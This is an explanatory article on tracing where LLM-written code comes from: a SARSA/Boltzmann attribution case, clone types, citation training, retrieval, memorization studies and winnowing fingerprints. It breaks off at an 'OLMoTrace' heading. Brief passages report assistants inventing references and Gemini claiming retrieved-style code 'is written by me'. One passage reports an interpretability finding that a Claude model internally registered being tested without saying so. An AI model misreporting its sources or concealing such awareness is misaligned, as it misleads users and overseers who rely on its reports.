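# Where code written by language models comes from: tracing sources and detecting invented components

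## What it means for generated code to have a source

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. It uses patterns that an automatic process called training extracted from a huge collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and public code. Programmers use these models to write new software and rework old software. The reworked program often runs, and sometimes runs better than the original, but it comes without references. The provenance of a piece of code is where its text or idea came from, and for generated code this is usually unknown.

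A small, well-documented case comes from *Combinatorial Optimization for All* (Chacón Sartori and Blum, 2025), which examines whether people without specialist training can use language models to improve existing optimization algorithms. One of the improved programs contained a technique that the original lacked, and the two researchers tried to work out where it had come from.

### Ten algorithms, five models

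The test problem was the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest closed tour that visits each city in a given set once. Chacón Sartori and Blum took ten programs for it from pyCombinatorial, a public Python library. Five were metaheuristics (general-purpose search methods, mostly with a random element), two used reinforcement learning, two were fixed rules of thumb, and one was an exact method that always finds the best tour given enough time.

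They sent each program to five models that ranked near the top in early 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an experimental Gemini, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt followed the same template, which included the whole original program and asked for better tours and faster convergence through "state-of-the-art techniques", with comments naming the technique behind each change. If the new program crashed or returned an invalid tour, they reported the fault to the model and asked for a correction. This produced fifty rewritten programs.

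They tuned every program that had adjustable settings, then ran the randomized ones thirty times on each of ten standard maps with 99 to 1,084 cities, allowing one second per city. The exact method would have taken far too long on maps that large, so they timed it on random maps of 10 to 15 cities.

By the authors' count, the models improved nine of the ten algorithms, all except a reinforcement learning method called Q-learning. They counted an algorithm as improved if any of its five rewrites clearly beat the original. Individual rewrites were much less successful. Claude's version of ant colony optimization did worse than the original on nine of the ten maps, and three of the five rewrites of the exact method ran slower than the program they were meant to speed up.

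### SARSA and Boltzmann exploration

The technique of unknown origin turned up in o1's version of SARSA. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and SARSA is one of the standard ways to do it. The name spells out the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. For the traveling salesman problem, the state $s$ is the current city and the action $a$ is the city to visit next. The program keeps a table $Q$ with an estimate of how good each such move is, and after every move it corrects one entry:

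$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the city just reached, and $a'$ is the move the program picks there. In o1's code, the reward is the negative of the distance, so shorter moves score higher. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

The program has to choose moves while the table is still mostly wrong. If it always took the move with the highest entry, it would keep repeating its early mistakes, so it needs some way to explore. A common one, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-looking move most of the time and a completely random one with a small probability $\epsilon$. Boltzmann exploration instead gives every move a probability that rises with its estimated value:

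$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

The sum runs over the available moves, which in o1's program are the cities not yet visited. The number $T$ is the temperature. Suppose three cities remain, with values of −1 for A, −2 for B and −3 for C:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, T = 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
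| Boltzmann, T = 10 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The program nearly always goes to A at a low temperature and chooses almost at random at a high one. When epsilon-greedy explores, it is as likely to pick the worst city as the second-best.

Among the SARSA programs, only o1's used this rule, and only o1's performed well on all ten maps. Chacón Sartori and Blum attributed the result to the rule. They added that language models cannot identify the exact book or article behind such a step. After reviewing the code, they thought the likely source was a 2017 paper, which they described as suggesting a Boltzmann operator for SARSA applied to the traveling salesman problem. Their prompt had asked for the name of the technique but not for a publication.

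### Checking the 2017 paper

The entry in their reference list is Asadi and Littman's *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2016 preprint that appeared at a conference the following year. The guess has some support, because the paper includes the Boltzmann formula and a step-by-step listing of SARSA with Boltzmann exploration, the combination in o1's program.

But Asadi and Littman print that listing to show that it can fail. They ran it on a decision problem with only two states, and the value estimates never settled. The cause is the average that Boltzmann exploration implies, which weights each value by its probability. This average can move further than the values that go into it, which a well-behaved average should never do. With two moves worth 0 and 2 and a temperature of 1, the average is about 1.76. Raising the 2 to 3 brings the average to about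 2.86, an increase of 1.10 from a change of 1. In the two-state problem, this leaves two different sets of values that both look like solutions, and SARSA bounces between them.

Their remedy is a different average, which they named mellowmax:

$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega x_i}\Big)$$

Mellowmax's output never changes by more than the largest change in any of its inputs, and its parameter $\omega$ acts like an inverse temperature. To choose actions with mellowmax, Asadi and Littman's version of SARSA solves an equation for the temperature in each state. They tested the method on random decision problems, a taxi that collects several passengers, and a simulated lunar lander. None of their experiments used the traveling salesman problem.

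So the description in *Combinatorial Optimization for All* is wrong about the application and misleading about the proposal. The code also gives little support to the attribution. The lines of o1's program that Chacón Sartori and Blum printed use the ordinary Boltzmann formula, which the mellowmax paper warns about, with a variable called `temperature`. They contain no mellowmax and no equation to solve. If they had used mellowmax, the case for that paper as the source would have been strong, because mellowmax distinguishes it from other accounts of Boltzmann exploration.

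That part is also much older. Asadi and Littman cite Littman's 1996 doctoral thesis for the flaw in the Boltzmann average, and *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) credits Littman with a counterexample from the same year. Asadi and Littman also cite a 1998 study in which Boltzmann exploration did remarkably well on the taxi problem. For SARSA, they cite Rummery and Niranjan (1994), engineers at Cambridge who introduced it as "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning". These dates are upper limits. The Boltzmann rule was in use in reinforcement learning by 1996, some two decades before the paper in question, and somebody may well have published it earlier.

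Chacón Sartori and Blum (2026) repeat the guess word for word in the journal version, which has the same title, but their discussion of limitations changed. The preprint describes the question of where generated code comes from as "a fascinating avenue for future research". The journal version describes it as a critical step toward reliable systems, because a model might produce "hallucinated" algorithm components or wrongly combine ideas from different sources, and basic testing might miss the fault.

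### Four different questions

A reader who asks where o1's Boltzmann lines came from could want to know any of four things: which existing text the lines match, which training documents shaped them, who first published the idea, or what the prompt contained. Naming one paper as the source treats these as a single question. (Detecting which model wrote a piece of code is another task altogether.)

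**Matching text.** Whether two pieces of code match depends on how much difference one allows. Researchers who study copied code, or code clones, distinguish four types. Take these four lines, which apply the Boltzmann rule:

```python
weights = np.exp(values / T)
total = weights.sum()
probs = weights / total
city = rng.choice(options, p=probs)
```

A Type 1 clone is the same code, apart from spacing and comments:

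```python
weights = np.exp(values/T)   # high values weigh more
total = weights.sum()
probs = weights/total
city = rng.choice(options, p=probs)
```

In a Type 2 clone the names differ as well:

```python
w = np.exp(q / temp)
s = w.sum()
p = w / s
nxt = rng.choice(free, p=p)
```

A Type 3 clone also has changed, added or missing statements. This one subtracts the largest value to keep the exponentials small, merges two lines and prints the result:

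```python
w = np.exp((q - q.max()) / temp)
p = w / w.sum()
print(p)
nxt = rng.choice(free, p=p)
```

Type 4 clones share only what they do:

```python
noise = rng.gumbel(size=len(values))
scores = values / T + noise
best = scores.argmax()
city = options[best]
```

This last fragment adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each city's value and picks the city with the largest total. This selects each city with exactly its Boltzmann probability, without computing any probabilities. A search for shared wording would not connect this fragment with the first.

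Real code seldom fits a single type. ChainerRL, a public library for reinforcement learning, has its own Boltzmann explorer. It passes the values to a ready-made softmax function (softmax is another name for the Boltzmann formula) and draws from all possible actions. o1's program computes the exponentials itself and draws only from unvisited cities. Both end by calling the same NumPy function for random choice. Any two competent programmers might produce this resemblance, so it is not evidence that o1's lines derive from ChainerRL.

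**Training documents.** Influence is much harder to establish than a match between two texts because it runs through the model, whose training works roughly as follows. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. During training, an algorithm compares these predictions with the token that comes next in a document and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection of documents.

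*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data, gives figures of up to 15 trillion tokens for FineWeb, a single collection of web text, and 671 billion parameters for the model DeepSeek-R1. Training on a document makes small changes to many parameters, which countless other documents also change. The survey notes that the parameters do not by default link back to the training data.

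To judge whether a document is a source of o1's lines, it is useful to ask whether o1 would have written them without that document. o1 would very probably have written them even if Asadi and Littman's paper had been missing from its training data, since the rule was decades old and in public software libraries. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company keeps that data secret. The wording also depends partly on chance. Models commonly draw each next token at random from the predicted probabilities, with a temperature that works like the $T$ in Boltzmann exploration, and Chacón Sartori and Blum set it to 1.0 for o1. A second run with the same prompt might have produced a program that matched different texts, or one without Boltzmann exploration, even though the training data would have been the same.

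**First publication.** Who deserves credit for an idea is a historical question, and the answer doesn't depend on the model. A model can learn a rule from the 1990s entirely from tutorials that never mention its origin. The code can also combine ideas with different origins. Rummery and Niranjan have a claim to SARSA, the Boltzmann rule has its own history, and the restriction to unvisited cities comes from the traveling salesman problem itself. A historian could trace all of these without finding any document that was in o1's training data.

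**The prompt.** Unlike training, a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters and affects only the current output, but it can supply most of the text. In this study, every prompt included a complete program, along with instructions to keep the main function's name and inputs and to list the functions left unmodified. With the genetic algorithm, for example, four of the five models kept the original function for creating the first set of tours. A search of public code would correctly match that function to pyCombinatorial. Because pyCombinatorial is public, the models may also have trained on it, but the match would not show whether they had, since the function was already in the prompt.

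The prompt is the easiest of the four to check, provided somebody has kept a copy. The prompt for o1's SARSA program is available, and neither the original program nor the template mentions the Boltzmann rule. The request for state-of-the-art techniques may have prompted o1 to add something, but the rule itself must have come from what o1 learned in training.

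## Why a language model cannot report its sources

o1 has no record of where its Boltzmann lines came from, because training does not keep one. If asked for the source, it would probably still generate an author, a year and a title.

### One training step

Take the line `probs = weights / total` from the earlier example, and suppose it appears in a tutorial in the training data. The training program gives the model the tutorial's text up to `probs = weights /`. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the softmax formula, the same one as in Boltzmann exploration, turns the scores into probabilities. Say `total` gets 50%, `sum` 30% and `n` 20%. The tutorial continues with `total`, so the program measures the error as

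$$L = -\ln p(\text{total}) = -\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$$

The error would be zero if `total` had a probability of 100%. The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect $L$, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the list of calculated effects, and $\eta$ for the step size. After this step, the model might give `total` 52% in the same place.

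In practice, the program processes passages in batches and averages the shifts they call for. For one parameter, the tutorial might call for a shift of +0.003, a news article for −0.001 and a recipe for +0.004. The program adds the average, +0.002, and discards the three separate figures, which nobody can recover from the average. The next batch shifts the same parameter again. At the end of training, the parameter is a single number, equal to its starting value plus the total of all the shifts.

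Normally, this procedure does not record that the tutorial caused part of a shift. A developer could log which passages went into each batch, but the log would be separate from the model. It would show only that the tutorial was present at a certain step, not what the tutorial contributed to a line of code that the model wrote a year later.

The tutorial is not stored in a separate set of parameters either. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the individual computing units, or neurons, of language models and found that models implement facts in a distributed manner (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

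### What the model does with the question

When a user asks which paper some code comes from, the question becomes part of the prompt and the model goes on predicting tokens as before. It has no training documents to look through. Its parameters make surnames, a year and a title likely to follow such a question, and make certain surnames more likely near certain kinds of code. The same process may produce a citation to the right paper, to a real paper about something else, or to a paper that does not exist.

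Early chatbots very often invented references. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes rates of 86% from Zuccon and colleagues (2023) and up to 91.4% from Chelli and colleagues (2024).

The prediction can also be right, most likely when the code is famous. Programmers have reprinted the fast inverse square root routine from the game Quake III Arena so often that the game's name appears next to the code on many pages. A model trained on those pages will very likely predict the game's name when asked for the source.

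A model can also reproduce a source's name or address because it was in a passage the model memorized. For example, in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) asked Bing CoPilot, a Microsoft assistant, for Python code that writes to an HTML file. The generated code contained the address of a page on the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, and one of the links that came with the answer led to identical code on the same site.

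Huang and colleagues measured how much a source's fame helps a model cite it correctly. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a few examples of answers with citations and then asked it questions without letting it search. On questions about Wikipedia articles, 23% of its citations supported the claims they were attached to. On questions about scientific papers, none of its citations were right, although its answers scored 93% for accuracy (with GPT-4.1 itself as the grader). None of its citations were right on questions about ordinary web pages either, but this result means little because a language model had made up titles for pages that lacked good ones, and GPT-4.1 could hardly have guessed them.

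Wikipedia is easier partly because its titles usually name their subject. In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues found that a small Llama model answered about 35% of trivia questions correctly but named the right Wikipedia article for about 60%. The model could often guess the title from the question without knowing the answer.

A model asked for the source of a SARSA program can correctly cite the algorithm's first publication by guessing "Rummery and Niranjan (1994)". That is a good guess for any SARSA program, no matter whose code the model learned from, so it doesn't identify the training documents behind the code.

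### Asking two assistants for links to their sources

Bifolco and colleagues wanted to know whether the links that some assistants supply with generated code lead to the code's likely origin. They first checked which assistants gave links. Bing CoPilot, which ran on GPT-4, and Google's Gemini did, but Llama 3, Code Llama, GitHub Copilot and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT did not.

The tasks came from CodeSearchNet, a public benchmark with 99 short requests such as "aes encryption" and "linear regression". The researchers combined these with six programming languages: Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. They kept the 278 combinations for which the benchmark's makers had already found a solution on the web, so an assistant could in principle have met each request by reproducing existing code. This makes it relatively easy to find sources in this test.

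Each prompt told the assistant that it was a senior developer in the language concerned and asked for a snippet (a short piece of code). CoPilot added links without further prompting. For about half of the requests, Gemini gave links only after the follow-up question "Where can I find more information about this code?" The researchers had also asked Gemini directly for its sources, and it often replied that the snippet "is written by me". This reply is worthless as evidence of where the code came from, but it is a natural continuation of a conversation in which the assistant has just produced code.

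Five of the researchers then checked the results by hand, with two independently reviewing each item. They first discarded trivial snippets, which anybody might write the same way, leaving 175 requests and 1,006 links for CoPilot, and 173 requests and 514 links for Gemini. For each link, they judged whether the page was relevant to the request. Separately, they judged whether code on the page was a likely origin of the generated snippet, going mainly by the names and fixed values (such as text strings) in the code. The two judges agreed on about 93% of links for relevance and 87% for likely origin.

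The published percentages for each language imply the following totals:

| | Bing CoPilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Links relevant to the request | 565 of 1,006 (56%) | 168 of 514 (33%) |
| Links relevant, but in another programming language | 105 (10%) | 18 (4%) |
| Links that failed or led to no code | 219 (22%) | 158 (31%) |
| Links to code resembling the output | 213 (21%) | 14 (3%) |
| Requests with at least one link to resembling code | 115 of 175 (66%) | 11 of 173 (6%) |

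In their abstract, Bifolco and colleagues report that 66% of CoPilot's links and 28% of Gemini's were relevant, which does not fit their own breakdown. The 66% happens to equal CoPilot's score in the last row, which measures something else. A page can be relevant to a request for AES encryption and still contain code quite unlike the code the assistant wrote. For provenance, it matters only whether the linked page's code resembles the assistant's, and for four out of five of CoPilot's links it did not.

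The gap between the assistants is much wider for resemblance than for relevance. Each CoPilot link was about eight times as likely as a Gemini link to lead to similar code, so the gap isn't explained by CoPilot giving nearly twice as many links per request. The kind of page linked probably matters more. CoPilot linked most often to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and to GitHub, where people post whole solutions. Gemini favored official documentation, which explains functions one by one and seldom includes a complete example. The follow-up question put to Gemini also asked for more information, and documentation is a reasonable answer to that.

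The researchers also compared the code automatically. A clone detector looked for stretches of at least 20 tokens that were Type 1 or Type 2 clones, and a second program compared how often each name and value occurred in the two snippets. Both measures were clearly higher for the links that the human judges had accepted, with some exceptions. For a Java request about case-insensitive search, the detector matched the whole generated snippet to code on a linked page, but the judges rejected the link because names, values and comments differed. Conversely, the detector found no match in a tutorial on permutations that split its program into pieces with explanations in between, but the judges considered the page a possible origin.

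The researchers report that both assistants searched for links after generating the code, so the results measure the two search systems more than what the models could report themselves. In a smaller test covering 30 of the requests, the researchers asked each assistant directly which of its links had the code most similar to its own. CoPilot never picked a link that the researchers judged relevant, and Gemini did so four times. The assistants only had to compare their code correctly with pages they had just listed, which required no memory of training.

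Even a close match does not prove where code came from. The code on a linked page might be a copy of something older or the output of a language model. The researchers found 29 linked pages that were last updated after the assistants' models had finished training. They also ran each request only once, and for Go they had only seven requests per assistant.

These assistants date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current ones. Bifolco and colleagues call for repeating the study with newer systems. The GPT-4.1 results in *Cite Pretrain* are more recent, but they concern factual questions, not code.

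### Training a model to cite

If training normally discards the source, a developer could try to teach the model the source as well. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and inserted it into the text. The model then learned to predict the identifier like any other token.

The researchers wrote 100,000 artificial documents, each mixing facts about where two to four invented people studied, where they worked and when they were born. Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier consisted of the first three letters of the people's last names, as in `bro-goo-aus-joh`. The researchers continued training TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on these documents, then trained it on questions paired with an answer and an identifier. These questions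 covered only half of the documents, and the test questions covered the other half.

For a question $z$, an answer $r$ and an identifier $c$, the second stage raises the probability

$$P(r \mid z)\;P(c \mid r, z)$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer given the question, and the second is the probability of the identifier given the question and the answer. So the model first produces an answer and then predicts an identifier that fits it. The model still predicts the identifier rather than looking it up, but the training data now contain the information needed to predict it well.

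When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of each document, the model learned to predict it from the whole document, which did not help with questions about a single fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. Khalifa and colleagues had to show the model each document several times with its sentences in a different order. The repeated identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

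An alternative left the identifier at the end of the document and trained the model to write out the rest of the document after its answer, and then give the identifier. This restored the context in which the identifier had originally appeared. It did less damage to the model's handling of ordinary text, but made the answers longer.

The researchers also limited the model's output to existing identifiers. This prevents the model from inventing sources, but it can still choose the wrong one.

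Huang and colleagues tried the approach on more realistic material: Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers, and fictional documents that their models could not have seen. They identified documents by title because, in an early test, a small model matched 53% of scientific papers to their titles but only 2% to structured number codes. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, mainly the one with 7 billion parameters.

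Adding the title to each passage, a method called passive indexing, helped very little. Repeating the title after each fact didn't help much either, in contrast to Khalifa and colleagues' result. Real documents don't consist of uniform one-sentence facts, and people ask about them in words that the documents don't use.

Their own method, active indexing, adds a large amount of artificial practice material. A language model writes questions that mention a document's title and ask about its contents, so that the trained model learns to get from source to fact. It also writes answers that combine several documents and name the source of each claim, which trains the opposite direction. This made the practice material about seven times as large as the original documents. The following table gives the percentage of citations that were correct:

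| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the format of citations | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Active indexing is a real improvement, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. A separate experiment with only the fictional documents shows why the passive method fails. After many repetitions, a passively trained model could name the title of 75% of the documents when it was given the full text, but only 6% when it was given just a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95% and 54%. A model can thus store the link between a document and its title and still be unable to use it when answering.

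Some of the remaining errors would easily mislead a reader. When asked about Boston's efforts to close its digital divide, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The title fits the subject, but the document does not support the claim. In another case, the model explained reasonably well why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a text about the far right in Canada.

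Scale is another obstacle. Huang and colleagues worked with 390 million tokens of documents. Expanding the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb sevenfold would produce more than 100 trillion tokens of artificial text. In Huang and colleagues' tests, larger models cited better, and results kept improving up to 16 times the original amount of text, but these experiments don't show what would happen in a model a hundred times the size. Khalifa and colleagues suggest restricting the method to sources known to be reliable. For code, this could mean a selection of well-maintained libraries, although neither team tested code.

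A citation can be counted as correct without naming the document the model learned the answer from. Both teams count a citation as correct if the document supports the answer or is the one the question was written from. In Khalifa and colleagues' artificial world, each fact appears in only one document, so a correct citation comes close to identifying the origin. This does not hold in the real world. Qwen had already learned a great deal from Wikipedia and the web before Huang and colleagues began, so it may have learned an answer from a different document than the one it correctly cites. Common code is even harder to trace, because so many documents would support the same lines.

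### Retrieval and its limits

Most systems that cite sources today use retrieval. A search program looks for documents that fit the user's question and adds the best few to the prompt, often numbered so that the model can cite them in its answer. Ordinary software passes the documents to the model, so it can save the search query, the exact text of each document and the time. For a programming assistant, the log could also include the files it opened and the documentation pages it fetched. Training leaves no such record, but this log reliably shows what was in the prompt.

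It does not show which of these documents the model used, if any. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a model may not rely on the text it retrieves. Suppose an assistant had fetched Asadi and Littman's paper before writing the SARSA program and had cited it next to the Boltzmann rule. The model could have written the same lines without the paper, as o1 did. The model also predicts the reference number, based on how well it fits the claim, and no separate process checks which passage affected the code.

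Some systems, apparently including CoPilot and Gemini, searched for sources only after finishing the answer. Such a search may well find the page the answer came from, since that page may have been in the training data, but the retrieved copy cannot have influenced an answer that was already written.

One partial check is to remove the cited document from the prompt and run the model again, several times because its output varies randomly. If the code changes consistently, the document influenced it. If the code stays the same, the model can produce it without the document, but may still have copied it the first time. Common code is especially hard to trace this way because a model can often produce it with or without the document. An unusual variable name or constant that appears only when the document is in the prompt very probably came from it.

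How well retrieval works also depends on the search method. Huang and colleagues compared a model that cited from memory after active indexing with one that cited the top five search results. The model citing from memory did better than a weak search method but worse than a strong one, and combining memory and search generally did best. Their retrieval setup also needed about 130 times as much input per question, which raises the cost of running it.

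### Looking inside the model

A model might contain more information about its sources than it reports. Some evidence suggests that language models have a limited ability to introspect, meaning to report correctly on their own internal state. Researchers can also read that state directly. It consists of activations, the numbers that the model computes from its parameters while it processes a particular text.

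*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of the model under study describes an activation in plain language, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though the descriptions became more informative as it went on. Anthropic used the tool to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was in a test, but its written output did not mention this.

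Other tools give shorter readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at intermediate stages of its computation. In their tests, it detected unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

When a model is writing a SARSA program, such tools could show that the concept of Boltzmann exploration was active before the term appeared. They might even show activation for "mellowmax", the averaging method from Asadi and Littman's paper, in a program that never uses it. That would be a useful clue that the model had learned something about the paper, but it could have learned it from a lecture or a blog post, and the activation would look much the same. Activations reflect how the parameters process the current text, and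 the parameters do not record how training produced them.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, in favor of research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The written reasoning that accompanies a program is therefore becoming a less complete account of how the model arrived at it, and researchers may have to inspect the model's internals to learn the rest.

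Lindsey describes investigations that try to establish what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved and what in the context led to its decision. The same methods might show why a model chose Boltzmann exploration over epsilon-greedy for a given prompt, but researchers would also need the documents themselves to connect that choice to particular ones. Hohensinner and colleagues state that any attempt to trace regions of a model back to their data requires the developer to disclose both the parameters and the sources. OpenAI has not published o1's parameters or its sources.

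## Matching generated code against known code

Anyone with a piece of generated code can search for the same text elsewhere, without access to the model that wrote it. The search can succeed only if the model reproduced a passage of its training data. Models sometimes do this, but how often depends heavily on the model, the passage and the prompt.

### How much code models memorize

In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen recent models to write 186 complete programs. Each program already existed in a public GitHub repository, but the models had only an empty folder and a written specification, with no internet access. Any long passage that a model's program shared with the original therefore came from the model's parameters or the specification, or was a coincidence.

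To measure the overlap, the researchers cut every file into overlapping runs of 12 tokens. If $G$ is the collection of runs in the generated program and $R$ the collection in the original repository, the overlap is

$$\frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}$$

At 100%, every run in the generated program also occurs in the original.

| Model | Highest overlap on any program | Programs above 50% | Programs above 75% |
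|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 33.3% or less | 0 | 0 |

Neither the specification nor coincidence can explain the highest overlap scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight other models, worked from the same specifications and passed every test on 61% of the programs, yet its overlap never exceeded 15%. A correct program therefore did not need the original's wording, and the models whose code closely matched the original had very probably memorized it. Memorization didn't reliably help them succeed, since Fable 5 succeeded about as often on its 30 high-overlap programs as on the rest, while Opus 5's success rate was about 10 percentage points higher on its 25 high-overlap programs than on the rest.

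Older experiments on open models found more memorization in larger models and with longer prompts. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2, a family of code models with public training data. They took 1,000 passages of Java from that data, gave the model the beginning of each and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50 tokens. The largest version, with 15 billion parameters, did so for 45.5% of the passages after a 100-token prompt and for 54.9% after a 250-token prompt. For the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 38.9% and 48.3%. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) had already reported that memorization grows roughly with the logarithm of a model's size.

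These rates are far higher than should be expected for ordinary code, because Salerno and colleagues chose passages with more than three duplicates in the training data. In a second experiment, they trained the models further on 20,000 Java files, in which they could count the copies of each passage. The largest model then correctly continued 7.5% of the passages that occurred once, 35.2% of those that occurred twice and 54.4% of those that occurred three times. It could already continue some of them before the extra training, but the training accounted for most of each figure. The training also reduced the share of the original 1,000 passages that the model could continue after 250 tokens, from 54.9% to 23.5%.

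Models memorize some kinds of text more readily than others. The largest StarCoder2 model reproduced about 80% of the passages that were mainly stored data and 76% of the license notices, but only 35% of the passages of program logic, which is the part that matters for tracing where an algorithm came from.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) report a more typical rate in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They tested several open models, including OLMo-3, for which the Allen Institute for AI has published versions from different stages of training. This let them compare versions from before and after a certain body of code entered the training. They selected functions of 10 to 50 lines with distinctive logic and gave both versions each function's opening line and some of the code before it. They counted a continuation as a near copy if it scored at least 0.75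 on BLEU, a measure of shared short word sequences on which identical texts score 1. For 0.3 to 1.0% of the functions, depending on the model and the programming language, the later version produced a near copy and the earlier one did not. The rate was up to 50% lower for OLMo-3 with 7 billion parameters than for OLMo-3 with 32 billion.

The 55% and 1% figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Salerno and colleagues asked for the next 50 tokens of passages with many copies, while Meeus and colleagues asked for whole functions and subtracted whatever the model could already write.

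### Winnowing

Plagiarism detection involved a similar search problem long before language models wrote code. MOSS, which many universities use to check programming assignments, relies on a method called winnowing. Winnowing gives each file a fingerprint, which is a small set of numbers, and two files that share a long enough passage will have some of these numbers in common. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) adapts winnowing for generated code.

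The program first strips out spaces, comments and other inessential text. It cuts what remains into overlapping pieces of $k$ characters, called k-grams, and converts each piece into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same piece. Then it slides a window of $w$ hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window. The hashes it keeps form the fingerprint.

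The line `p = w / w.sum()`, from the earlier Type 3 clone, is short enough to work through by hand with $k = 3$ and $w = 4$. Without spaces it has eleven characters, which give nine 3-grams. A simple hash numbers the letters from 1 to 26 and the signs `=`, `/`, `.`, `(` and `)` from 27 to 31, adds the first character's number, twice the second's and three times the third's, and keeps the last two digits of the total. For `sum` the total is 19 + 42 + 39 = 100, so the hash is 00.

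| 3-gram | `p=w` | `=w/` | `w/w` | `/w.` | `w.s` | `.su` | `sum` | `um(` | `m()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 39 | 57 | 48 | 61 | 38 | 30 | 00 | 37 | 66 |

The first window contains 39, 57, 48 and 61, so the program keeps 39. The next window moves one place to the right and contributes 38, and the one after that contributes 30. The last three windows all contain 00. The fingerprint is therefore 00, 30, 38 and 39.

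To compare two fingerprints $A$ and $B$, the program divides the number of hashes they share by the number of different hashes in both together, a ratio called the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here is the result for two variants of the line, one with a new name for the output and one with a new name for the variable `w`:

| Line | Fingerprint | Hashes shared with the original | Jaccard similarity |
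|---|---|---|---|
| `probs = w / w.sum()` | 00, 21, 30, 38, 42 | 00, 30, 38 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| `p = q / q.sum()` | 00, 21, 24 | 00 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |

The second variant still shares a hash because `.sum()` is unchanged. Two files with $k + w - 1$ consecutive characters in common share a full window of hashes, and therefore its minimum. In the example, this length is six characters, the length of `.sum()`. Gurioli and colleagues use $k = 5$ and $w = 4$, so for them it is eight.

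The two variants also share the hash 21, which comes from `bs=` in one and `p=q` in the other. Such collisions are frequent with only 100 possible hashes and rarer with the 65,536 that Gurioli and colleagues use. A detector could replace all variable names with one placeholder before hashing. This would remove the effect of the renaming, but it would make more unrelated code look alike.

To search a large collection, MOSS keeps an index of the files containing each hash. It ignores the most common hashes, looks up the rest starting with the rarest, and ranks the files it finds by Jaccard similarity. Gurioli and colleagues found that search time still grew almost in proportion to the size of the collection, which is a problem when a model was trained on billions of files.

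### OLMoTrace and exact passages

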